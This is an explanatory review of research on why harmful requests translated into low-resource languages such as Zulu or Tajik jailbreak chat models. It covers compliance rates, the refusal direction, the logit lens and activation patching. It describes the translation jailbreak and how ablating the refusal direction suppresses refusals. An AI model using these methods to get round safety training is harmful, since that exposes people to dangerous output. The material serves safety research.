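# English-centred internal processing as an explanation of low-resource-language jailbreaks

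## The jailbreak and the explanation proposed for it

Developers train large language models such as GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is any way of presenting such a request that gets the model to answer it. One of the simplest is to translate the request into a *low-resource language*, one with little text in the model's training data, such as Zulu, Yoruba or Tajik. A model that refused the English original often answers the translation.

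One of several proposed explanations is that the model represents meaning in a form close to English, safety training acts on that form, and a request in a low-resource language isn't converted into it well enough to trigger a refusal. This explanation is attractive because most training text is English, and because it suggests that bringing the request closer to the English-like form should restore refusals. But it depends on several separate claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

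### The GPT-4 experiment

In the best-known demonstration, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard test set, into twelve languages. They sent every translation to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. They labelled a reply a bypass if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one usable step towards it, and a rejection if the model refused. They labelled the rest unclear; these were gibberish, misreadings of the request, or descriptions of the harmful words without any advice.

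In English, fewer than 1% of the requests got through. These are the percentages for English and eight of the twelve other languages, under the resource levels that the team used:

| Language | Resource level | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Italian | high | 0.58 | 99.23 | 0.19 |
| Hindi | high | 6.54 | 91.92 | 1.54 |
| Thai | mid | 10.38 | 85.96 | 3.66 |
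| Bengali | mid | 13.27 | 80.77 | 5.96 |
| Zulu | low | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | low | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | low | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | low | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |

The 79% success rate usually quoted from this experiment combines the results for four low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues assumed an attacker who could try all four, and counted a request as a success if at least one of them produced a harmful answer. By that rule, 79.04% of the requests succeeded, against 21.92% for the mid-resource group and 10.96% for the high-resource group. The average success rate across the four low-resource languages, taken individually, was about 35%.

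If the same requests had succeeded in all four languages, the combined success rate would have been no higher than Zulu's 53%. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been about 84%. The actual rate was 79%, close to the second figure, so which requests succeeded depended heavily on the language. One would expect this variation from a weak, noisy internal signal, but patchy machine translation would also produce it.

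In both Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of GPT-4's replies were unclear. In Hmong it refused less than 5% of the time but complied less than 30% of the time, so refusals fell much more than harmful answers rose. In some of the unclear replies, GPT-4 repeated phrases endlessly, explained what a computer virus is without saying how to release one, or took the word "script" to mean a play. In others it only named the language or translated the request into English, which suggests that it had recovered at least part of the meaning but neither acted on it nor refused it. Replies in which the model said that it did not understand the language were counted as rejections, so some of the refusals in the table may be failures of comprehension.

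Many of the harmful replies were nonetheless coherent and on topic when translated back. They were less detailed than the replies to a well-known English jailbreak prompt that the team ran for comparison, which succeeded 55.77% of the time. Yong and colleagues took this as proof that GPT-4 was capable enough in these languages to be dangerous. They blamed the unequal spread of safety training data across languages and described the failure as "mismatched generalization", meaning that a model has abilities in areas its safety training did not cover. They conceded that they had shown how the attack works but not why. GPT-4 is a closed model, so they could not examine its internal states.

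Other teams found the same pattern soon afterwards. Machine translation could have explained the result of the first experiment, but *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) used native speakers to translate the requests into nine languages and still found harmful output about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that 35% of GPT-4's replies were harmful in low-resource languages, compared with 1% in high-resource ones. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a gap in a newer open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose compliance rate was 4.9% in English and 92.0% in Tajik.

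### Layers, training and resource levels

Any explanation that appeals to an "internal form" needs some account of what is inside a model. A language model cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, a *vector*, which then passes through a stack of *layers*. The smallest model in the Llama-2 family, an open family that Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied, uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. Each layer looks at the vectors of the current token and of the tokens before it, computes an update and adds it:

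$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \text{update}$$

Here $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are a token's vector as it enters and leaves the layer. Researchers call the running vector the *residual stream* because layers add to it rather than replace it. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The vector has to correspond to words of a particular language only at the input and output. In between, it can take whatever form proved useful in training, so it makes sense to ask whether that form is English.

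Models acquire their abilities and their refusals in different stages of training. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token from an enormous body of text. According to Wendler and colleagues, English made up 89.7% of the Llama-2 corpus and German only 0.17%, though that was still 3.4 billion tokens. *Safety training* comes later and uses far less data. Developers train the model on examples of good behaviour, then adjust it using a second model trained on human ratings to predict which replies people prefer. Most of this material is in English. A model can therefore gain a working knowledge of a language in pretraining without ever being shown a refusal in that language.

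Studies define "low-resource" differently. Yong and colleagues used a scale by Joshi and colleagues that sorts languages into six classes by the amount of raw and labelled text available. They called the bottom three classes low-resource, the fourth mid-resource and the top two high-resource. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, used a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with above 1% counted as high-resource, 0.1% to 1% as medium-resource and below 0.1% as low-resource. Hindi and Arabic are high-resource under the first scheme and medium-resource under the second. Ivanova studied Belarusian as a low-resource language, although it is in the same Joshi class as Thai, which Yong and colleagues called mid-resource. The number of speakers is also a poor guide. Yoruba has about 47 million native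 speakers and Belarusian about 5 million, yet Belarusian ranks a class higher. Averages over "low-resource languages" from two papers may cover quite different languages, so it is safer to compare results language by language.

### The refusal direction

To say that a signal is "too weak to trigger refusal", one needs a way to measure the signal. The usual tool is the *refusal direction*, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. They reported that a single direction in the residual stream controlled refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. The recipe is short. Run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, record the vectors at a chosen layer and token position, average each set and subtract:

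$$r = \text{mean(harmful)} - \text{mean(harmless)}$$

Researchers do this at many layers and keep the direction whose removal lowers refusal the most. In the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested, the best layer was the 10th, 15th or 20th, always somewhere in the middle of the model. They scale $r$ to length 1 and call the result $v$. A prompt's *harm score* is $h \cdot v$, which is how far its vector $h$ extends along $v$.

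Suppose, for illustration, that each vector has two numbers instead of thousands, and that harmful English prompts average (4, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 0), so the refusal direction lies along the first number, and a prompt's harm score is that number. A harmful request in Tajik might land at (2, 6), where the large second number reflects the language. Its harm score of 2 is closer to the harmless average of 1 than to the harmful average of 4, and a model that refuses at scores of 3 and above would answer the request.

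A difference between averages shows only that the two sets of prompts look different inside the model. They might differ in topic or phrasing, and the model might make no use of the difference. Interventions address this. To remove the direction, researchers subtract from every vector its component along $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the model then stops refusing harmful prompts, refusal depended on that component. To add the direction, they push the vector along it by some amount $\lambda$:

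$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda v$$

If the model then refuses harmless prompts, the component is enough to trigger a refusal without harmful content. Arditi and colleagues found both effects. The second test is more informative for low-resource languages because it can show whether the model would have refused a prompt it answered if the prompt's harm score had been higher.

A single direction is probably too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven sets of refusals, including those made on safety grounds and those made because the model lacks some ability. It found that they correspond to distinct directions, although steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of one multilingual model, poses a greater difficulty for the single-direction account. It found that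 the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts was almost the same in English and in Indic languages, with a cosine of about 0.90 (1 means parallel, 0 means perpendicular). But the change in the residual stream that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to that direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10. Registering harm and producing a refusal may therefore be separate steps in separate layers, so a model could register a prompt as harmful and still not refuse it.

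### The explanation in four links

With these terms in hand, the English-centred explanation comes to four claims:

1. In its middle layers, a model represents the meaning of a prompt in an English-like form, whatever language the prompt is in.
2. Prompts in low-resource languages reach that form poorly, so their vectors end up far from those of English prompts with the same meaning.
3. The features that trigger refusal read from the English-like form.
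4. A harmful prompt in a low-resource language therefore produces too weak a harm signal, and the model complies.

Each link in the explanation could be false even if the others are true. The first could hold for French and German without giving us much reason to think it holds for Tajik. The third is about which features safety training tied to refusal, and safety training in English could equally have tied refusal to features that aren't specific to English. The fourth is causal, so it requires both that harm scores are lower in Yoruba and that raising them restores refusals.

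The chain also has to explain why the meaning of a Zulu request would be too faint in the middle layers to support a refusal when it is clear enough to support an answer. A model that writes a coherent, harmful answer must have understood the request. The most likely explanation is a threshold. Refusal might switch on only above a certain harm score, which safety training set to suit English prompts, while the quality of an answer declines gradually as the signal weakens. The model would then understand some prompts well enough to answer them but register them too weakly to refuse. If no such prompts exist, the fourth link is doubtful.

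### Translation into English, or a space that lies nearer to English

English-centred processing can mean two different things. In the strong version, the model in effect translates the prompt into English, processes it in English and translates the result back. In the weak version, the model maps all languages into a shared concept space that lies nearer to English than to other languages.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, assume something like the strong version. They state that models often process safety logic through "internal English translation", and they describe a "think in English" pathway for low-resource languages. They say that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili mostly fail to enter the region that the model has learned to treat as unsafe in English, which amounts to links 2 to 4. They take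 the translation step from earlier work. Their own experiments compare the directions in which harmful prompts shift the residual stream in different languages, which cannot show whether the model translated anything.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, come closest to arguing for the strong version from direct evidence. They compare the hypotheses that models operate in a space centred on English, in a language-neutral space, or in a space specific to the input language, and they favour the first. On their reading, models make key decisions in a representation closest to English and only then translate content words into the output language.

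Wendler and colleagues hold the weak version. They concluded that Llama-2 works in an abstract concept space biased towards English, and explicitly rejected the idea that it first translates into English and then restarts its computation from there. Neither team set out to explain jailbreaks, and both drew their main evidence from languages such as French, German and Chinese, each of which makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl.

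The strong version arguably explains the jailbreak less well than the weak version. If the model translated a Zulu request into English, the features that trigger refusal should respond to it as usual. Refusal should then fail mainly where the internal translation failed, and in those cases the answer should go wrong too. A defender of the strong version can reply that the translation keeps the gist but loses the harmful nuance, which is roughly what Oppong's team suggest for culturally specific wording. That reply is harder to defend for plain requests translated word for word, which the GPT-4 experiment used. The weak version is more flexible because it allows a prompt to be mapped only partly into a shared space.

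Many safety researchers do not choose between the two. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, for instance, describe English as an "implicit pivot" and attribute the jailbreaks to harmful and harmless prompts lying too close together outside English, which is a form of link 4. Aziz and colleagues call weak representation of harm in low-resource languages the "common explanation" and dispute it. That dispute need not involve English. A harm signal could be too weak in Yoruba even if the model's concept space were neutral between languages, so evidence for link 4 alone does not support link 1.

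### What the rival explanations predict

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists uneven pretraining, a lack of preference data from native speakers, poor transfer of safety representations and weak evaluation as causes of the gap. All of them may contribute, but experiments can distinguish between them because they imply different ways to close the gap. If the English-centred explanation is right, strengthening the harm signal inside the model should restore refusal without adding training data or improving the model's comprehension of the language.

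The jailbreak may work because the model has seen hardly any refusals in languages such as Yoruba. If so, refusal rates should rise with the amount of safety training in each language, and training on Yoruba refusals should make the model refuse harmful Yoruba prompts even if it still represents them as far from English as before. Yong's team lean towards this explanation, but *The Language Barrier* found little or no improvement from safety training in low-resource languages and attributes the problem to pretraining.

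If poor comprehension explains the model's failures to refuse, those failures should cluster on requests it cannot correctly restate, and its replies to those requests should be mostly vague, confused or off topic.

If measurement error from bad translations or bad grading accounts for much of the gap, the gap should change size when researchers check the translations, allow longer replies and record refusals separately from harmless failures. Such error can also make the gap look smaller than it is. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) points out that many non-English scripts use more tokens, so a fixed length limit cuts off more of the replies and lowers their harm scores. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) warns that a reply can be harmless without being a refusal, as most of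 GPT-4's replies in Hmong were.

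## What the logit lens shows in the middle layers

Most of the evidence for the first link in the explanation, that a model represents a prompt's meaning in an English-like form, comes from the *logit lens*. This method turns a vector from a middle layer into a list of likely next words, and researchers then check which language those words belong to. The results are striking but easy to overinterpret.

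### How the lens works

After its last layer, a model multiplies the current token's vector by a large table of numbers, the *unembedding matrix* $U$. The matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, which means 32,000 rows in Llama-2. Multiplying a row by the vector gives that token a score, or *logit*, and the score is high when the vector points the same way as the row. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

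$$z = U h, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Normally the model does this once, at the end. But the vector contains the same number of values in every layer, so one can apply the same step to the vector $h_j$ that leaves layer $j$:

$$P_j = \text{softmax}(U h_j)$$

In practice, researchers first apply the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The final vector is $h_j$ plus the updates from all later layers. The lens leaves out those updates, so it gives the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped at layer $j$.

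Wendler and colleagues introduce the method with an example in which Llama-2 has to translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word should go. In the early layers, the lens applied to the vector at that last token returns nothing that fits the context. In the middle layers the top word is "flower", and the correct answer, "花", overtakes it only near the end. The prompt contains no English, so the model can't have copied "flower" from it.

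### Llama-2 on single words

Wendler and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. The training corpus was mostly English, and only 0.13% of it, about 2.6 billion tokens, was Chinese.

A decoded token doesn't always reveal its language. For instance, "an" is a word in English, French and German. The team therefore needed prompts with one obvious answer that could belong to only one language. Chinese suited this best because many Chinese words are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. They searched the vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translation was also a single token, and found 139, mostly nouns. They also tested 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words, after discarding any that began with the same token as the English translation. Many of these words take several tokens, so they added up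 the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word.

The experiments used three tasks. The translation task works like the "fleur" example. In the repetition task, the model copies a word in the same language. In the cloze task, it fills in a missing word, such as "ball" in a sentence about what people use to play soccer and basketball.

Translation and cloze tasks gave the same pattern at all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's and rose steeply in the last five layers. English also rose first in tests with German, French and Russian, and a smaller test on Mistral-7B, from another model family, gave the same result for Chinese.

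The pattern was weaker in the repetition task, and in Chinese the probability of the correct word rose alongside that of the English word or faster. Wendler and colleagues suspect tokenisation is the reason. All of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The pattern seems to be weaker when a language has its own tokens for whole words.

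### The geometry behind the concept space

After measuring the vectors directly, Wendler and colleagues rejected the strong version of the explanation, in which the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花". The logit lens results alone would fit that version.

Each row of $U$ is itself a vector with as many values as $h$, so one can ask how closely a middle-layer vector resembles the vectors of actual tokens. The team measured this with a quantity they call *token energy*, $E(h)$:

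$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean squared cosine between } h \text{ and each token vector}}{\text{mean squared cosine between pairs of token vectors}}$$

A value of 100% would mean $h$ is as close to the token vectors as a typical token vector is. When the 70B model translated into Chinese, its layers fell into three phases. The table gives the spread of the predictions in bits. A spread of 15 bits would mean all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, and 1 bit corresponds to an even choice between two tokens.

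| Layers | Spread of predictions | Token energy | More probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Most of the vector is unrelated to the next word, even in the phase where English dominates. Wendler and colleagues propose that the first phase assembles tokens into words and larger units. The second holds an abstract concept, together with information about the context and the target language. The third turns the concept into a word and discards the rest. They argue that the concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the model saw much more English in training.

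A toy example, adapted from their sketch, shows how this could work. Suppose a vector has three numbers. The first stands for language, with negative values for English and positive values for Chinese. The second stands for the concept of a flower, and the third for everything else. Let the row for "flower" be (−1, 2, 0) and the row for "花" be (1, 1, 0), so that the English word is more strongly tied to the concept. A middle-layer vector of (0, 3, 5) has no language component, but "flower" scores 6 and "花" scores 3. The third number is the largest in the vector but affects neither score. If these were the only two tokens, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 95%. If later layers then change the vector to (4, 3, 0), the scores become 2 and 7, and "花" gets 99%. The lens output goes from English to Chinese although the vector never had an English component.

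The token energy figures fit this account but don't prove it. Token energy is as low in layers 1–40 as in layers 41–70, so a low value doesn't identify a concept space. It also reaches only 30% when the model is about to write a Chinese word. The figures do count against the idea that the model produces an English word halfway through and starts again from it, because we would then expect token energy to rise in the middle layers as well as at the end.

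### Whole sentences

Predicting a single noun is a narrow task. Schut and colleagues applied the lens to open-ended text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, using four newer models. The developers of these models list very different numbers of training languages: 23 for Aya-23-35B, eight for Llama-3.1-70B, five for Mixtral-8x22B and only English for Gemma-2-27b. (Gemma could still write in the other four languages, so its corpus must have contained some text in them.)

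In one example from Schut and colleagues, Llama-3.1-70B continues a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly. The lens shows "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model writes "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it shows no English counterparts for small words such as "du" and "le". In a Dutch example, "growing" appears several tokens before the model writes "kweken", the Dutch verb for this. Schut and colleagues suggest that the model may be planning ahead in English.

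To measure how common this is, they had each model generate 720 sentences. For every generated word, they collected the English words that the lens had produced and asked GPT-4o to find the closest match and score it from 1 to 5. They counted a word as routed through English if the match scored at least 4, which meant a close synonym or an exact translation. These are the percentages of words that met that standard:

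| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 72 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
| Aya-23-35B | 58 | 49 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

Some of these matches are words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch, which make it impossible to tell which language the model had selected. That can't explain the 71% for Gemma in Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English. The scoring was fairly generous, though. The instructions to GPT-4o, for example, count "how" as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"). The team checked 100 of the scores by hand. The scoring covered only English matches, so the percentages don't measure how often a Dutch sentence also passed through another language, such as German.

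The model trained on the most languages relied least on English, and the one trained mainly on English relied on it most. Schut and colleagues think model size may matter too, because smaller models have less room for separate representations. But Aya is half the size of Llama and routed fewer words through English, so size can't fully explain the difference.

The differences between languages are harder to interpret. Llama's developers list French and German as training languages but not Dutch or Mandarin, and Llama routed slightly fewer words through English in Dutch and Mandarin than in French and German. This is weakly consistent with the second link, the idea that a language with less training text reaches the English-like form less well. Mixtral's developers also list French and German but not Dutch or Mandarin, yet its figures show no such pattern.

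In all four models, nouns and verbs often went through English, but in Aya and Llama, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did. The explanation of the jailbreak could still hold, because nouns and verbs carry most of what makes a request harmful. The pattern fits less well with the idea that the model translates whole sentences, since a full translation would include function words too. The evidence on function words is mixed. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) applied the lens to prompts pairing English with Norwegian Nynorsk. The combined probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. The two results may not conflict, because that analysis adds up the probability of a fixed list of English words, whereas Schut and colleagues looked for the English equivalent of each word the model wrote.

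### Steering with English vectors

Schut and colleagues also changed the vectors to see how the output responded. They used the same procedure as adding the refusal direction, but with a vector that represents a topic. To get a vector for love, for example, they subtracted the model's vectors for sentences about hate from its vectors for sentences about love. They did this for words such as "animal", "bouquet" and "thermodynamics", with ten prompts and ten example sentences per word in each of five languages. Native speakers corrected the data.

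They then added a topic vector while the model was writing, along with a second vector that pushed the model towards the intended output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and didn't become incoherent or repetitive. In general, topic vectors made from English sentences worked best. For example, a vector made from English sentences about animals was better at making a model mention animals in French than one made from French sentences. English vectors also depended least on the choice of layer.

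The team argues that if models used one universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. English vectors work better, so the team concludes that the model selects its topic words in English.

English topic vectors may instead have an advantage because they give the best estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The vectors from different languages were already very similar, with a cosine of about 0.8. The models have seen far more English than any other language, and English words are split into fewer tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, the target words averaged 1.39 tokens in English and between 1.80 and 2.12 in the other languages. Either difference could make the English vectors less noisy, even in a language-neutral space. The experiment doesn't distinguish between this explanation and an English-centred space. The advantage may also be small. Schut and colleagues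 cite concurrent work in which English vectors did about as well as those from the target language, or slightly better.

In another experiment, they took a model's vectors for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch, blended them in varying proportions and let the model continue from the blend. Accuracy generally stayed between the English and Dutch levels, so the two languages seem to share a representation of the fact. The models tended to answer in English, which the team count as further evidence for an English-centred space. But the team also note that models often switch to English when prompted in another language, and this tendency could arise as late as the output stage.

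### Why the two teams disagree

Schut and colleagues say that their results contest the conclusion of Wendler's team, but the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Schut and colleagues use "universal space" to mean one in which "cat" and the Dutch "kat" have the same representation and steering vectors from every language work equally well. Their finding that English vectors steer better is evidence against such a space. However, the concept space that Wendler and colleagues describe is already biased towards English, so one would expect English vectors to have some advantage in it.

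Part of the remaining difference comes from what each team measured. Schut and colleagues point out that a model might encode a concept in one form and use another when it writes. They think Wendler's experiments bear more on encoding and their own more on generation. The tasks also differ in whether the prompt has a single correct next token or is an open-ended sentence with many possible continuations.

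Both teams found that representations of content words lie closer to English than to the output language. This shared finding matters more for explaining the jailbreak than their disagreement does, and it is all that the first link in the explanation requires. Neither team's results imply that the model translates a prompt into English sentences.

### What the lens cannot settle

The logit lens converts each vector into probabilities for the tokens in the model's vocabulary. Softmax makes those probabilities sum to 1, so even a vector that represents a concept in no particular language comes out as words. The toy example shows that the lens therefore can't distinguish English from a language-neutral code that happens to lie near English.

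The vocabulary also favours languages that have their own tokens. Only one of the 99 Estonian words Wendler and colleagues tried was a single token in Llama-2. If a model represented a concept in Estonian, the lens could show only the first fragment of the word, while the English equivalent might appear whole. The weaker detour the team found for Chinese could therefore mean that models rely less on English when a language has its own tokens, or that the lens detects such languages better.

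Frequent English tokens may also have an advantage because training on mostly English text shaped the unembedding matrix. This can't be the whole explanation, because a general preference for common English words would produce "the" more readily than "flower". It should also appear in the early layers, where the predictions were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary. But it could make "flower" more likely than "花" once the model represents the concept.

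Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared several methods of identifying the language of the same internal vectors, in up to 12 models and 27 languages, to test how much the result depends on the method. The ordinary logit lens gave the most weight to English. Another method, which grouped vectors by language without using the vocabulary and then matched new vectors to those groups, found much less English. In Llama-3.1, between half and three quarters of the way through the layers, the lens still strongly favoured English, while the grouping method already favoured the language of the task.

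The grouping method's results may also be misleading, because they may reflect traces of script or tokenisation rather than the language in which the model handles meaning. Bayazit and colleagues don't say which method is right, because there is no independent way to check. But their results suggest that the English bias isn't purely an artefact of the lens. When they applied the lens to translation between languages other than English, English competed more strongly in Llama-2 than in Aya-23 or Apertus, two models with better multilingual abilities.

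A *tuned lens* might seem to be the obvious remedy. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced it because the ordinary lens is unreliable: models may represent the same feature differently at different layers, and on some models the lens fails to give plausible predictions at all. One of these is BLOOM, a multilingual model that would have made a useful comparison. The tuned lens first passes each layer's vector through a learned adjustment, made up of a matrix $A_j$ and an offset $b_j$:

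$$P_j = \text{softmax}(U(A_j h_j + b_j))$$

Researchers train the tuned lens's adjustment, $A_j$ and $b_j$, so that the result matches the model's final layer as closely as possible. If the middle-layer vector encodes "flower" and the model goes on to write "花", the best adjustment turns "flower" into "花", and the English disappears from the readout even though it was in the vector. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens for this reason, and Bayazit and colleagues found that it did shift probability towards the language of the task. So a tuned lens that shows no English is weak evidence that the model isn't using any.

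Neither lens changes anything in the model, so the word "flower" could still be a by-product that the later layers ignore. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, therefore treats logit lens results as suggestive rather than causal evidence. To show that a model uses what the lens displays, researchers need an intervention such as steering or activation patching.

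The lens also misses any part of the vector that doesn't affect the next word, which was most of the vector in Llama-2's middle layers. A harm signal could be in that part, so a prompt's harm score might be high or low whether or not the prompt decodes into recognisable English words.

### The languages and prompts tested

The main results of both studies come from languages with plenty of training text, but Wendler and colleagues also ran a small test of Llama-2-7B on Estonian, which they describe as low-resource. In the translation task, the English word again came first and the Estonian word followed in the final layers, though the model succeeded much less often than in the main languages. In the repetition task, Estonian overtook English as early as the middle layers. The cloze task was too hard for the model, whose probability of giving the right word was 0%. Lens results are difficult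 to interpret when the model can't do the task, and this problem will be common in low-resource languages. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no trace in Swahili of the English descriptor words it searched for.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* reports many Chinese tokens when the logit lens is applied to Qwen-3, whose predecessor Qwen2.5 showed the very large gap between English and Tajik. If such models lean towards Chinese as well as English, the explanation would need to refer to the dominant training languages rather than to English alone.

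Another gap is that both teams used harmless text and neither measured refusals. Bayazit and colleagues found little systematic shift towards English when they compared models before and after instruction tuning, so the training that teaches a model to refuse may not change its internal language much.

Neither team studied safety directly, but Schut and colleagues incidentally found that vulgar words sometimes appeared in the decoded middle layers while a model was writing innocuous sentences. In Llama-3.1-70B the rate was 18.35% in Dutch, against 6.25% in English, 8.13% in German and 11.25% in French. They point out that the model had safety training in English, French and German but not in Dutch, and suggest that such gaps could make it more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Mandarin doesn't fit that pattern, because it isn't among the model's eight safety-trained languages either, yet its rate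 was 7.19%, lower than in French or German.

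## Whether the shared representation is English or language-neutral

The logit lens can't show whether the "flower" in Llama-2's middle layers is an English word or a language-neutral concept that lies near English. To find out, researchers have swapped parts of the computation between prompts and observed how the output changed. They have also compared models trained on different mixtures of languages, because a preference for English that comes from the training data should change when the data does.

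### Activation patching

*Activation patching* copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another. Researchers run the model on a source prompt and save the vector at one layer $j$ and one token. They then run it on a target prompt, replace the vector at the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish:

$$h^{(j)}_{\text{target}} \leftarrow h^{(j)}_{\text{source}}$$

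If the output moves towards the answer to the source prompt, the copied vector contained information that later layers use. If the output does not change, the vector may not have contained that information, or later layers may have recovered the original answer from the other tokens, which the patch did not alter.

### Separating the concept from the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched Llama-2-7B while it translated single words. For example, the source prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt began with five worked examples. For 200 pairs of prompts, the team copied the vector at the last token before the answer from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. The model's layers are numbered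 from 0 to 31.

| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

Patching before layer 12 made no difference because the last token's vector didn't yet contain anything specific to the translation. From layer 12 the vector specified the output language but not the concept. The model therefore switched to Italian and still read "lemon" from the French word earlier in the prompt. From about layer 16 the vector contained the concept as well, and the model wrote "libro". (The ranges meet at layer 16 because the concept arrives over several layers.)

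Dumas and colleagues considered two accounts of how a model represents concepts across languages. In the first, the model represents concepts separately from languages, so it needs only one decoding step for each output language. In the second, every concept vector belongs to a particular language, and the model needs a different translation step from each language to each of the others. Ten languages would then require 90 translation steps instead of ten decoding steps.

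To decide between the two accounts, the team moved the patch to the last token of the word being translated and replaced that token's vector at one layer and all later ones. They first copied vectors from a single source prompt. When the patch began anywhere in layers 0–15, Llama-2 wrote "book" in Chinese. The first experiment had never produced this combination, but it is consistent with both accounts.

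They then averaged the vectors from five source prompts for the same concept. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and each prompt had a different output language. If a vector is the sum of a concept part $c$ and a language part $\ell_i$, the average over $k$ prompts is:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c+\ell_i)=c+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_i$$

Averaging keeps the concept at full strength and blurs the language parts together. If each language had its own vector for "book", averaging should weaken each one. For instance, the average of five vectors at right angles to one another would contain only a fifth of each.

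The average gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than a single prompt did. Dumas and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which errors peculiar to one language cancel out. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement came from mixing languages, not just from using more prompts. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama-2-70B, Qwen 1.5 and the multilingual Aya-23-8B.

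They also put averaged vectors into a prompt that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when given the word directly, or slightly closer. So the vectors are useful for more than choosing the next word in a translation.

This is good evidence against separate concepts for each language, but it doesn't show that the shared concept is language-neutral. If Llama-2 converted "Buch", "boek" and "libro" into an English representation of "book", all the vectors would share that English component, and averaging would preserve it. Dumas and colleagues call the representation "language-agnostic" because it doesn't depend on the language of the prompt, but an English pivot would also meet that definition.

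The experiments also used simple words. The team say they didn't test complex concepts, or ones tied to a single language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. The harm in a request often depends on how several words combine, and the experiments don't show whether such combinations are shared across languages as fully as a simple concept like "book".

### Models with a different dominant language

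English may have its special position only because it dominates the training data. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, tested this with three 13-billion-parameter models, Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp learned from equal amounts of English and Japanese from the start. The table gives the language shares for Llama-2's original training, Swallow's further training and LLM-jp's training.

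| Model | English | Japanese | Lens output in the middle layers when writing Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | English |
| Swallow | 10% | 90% | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | mostly Japanese |

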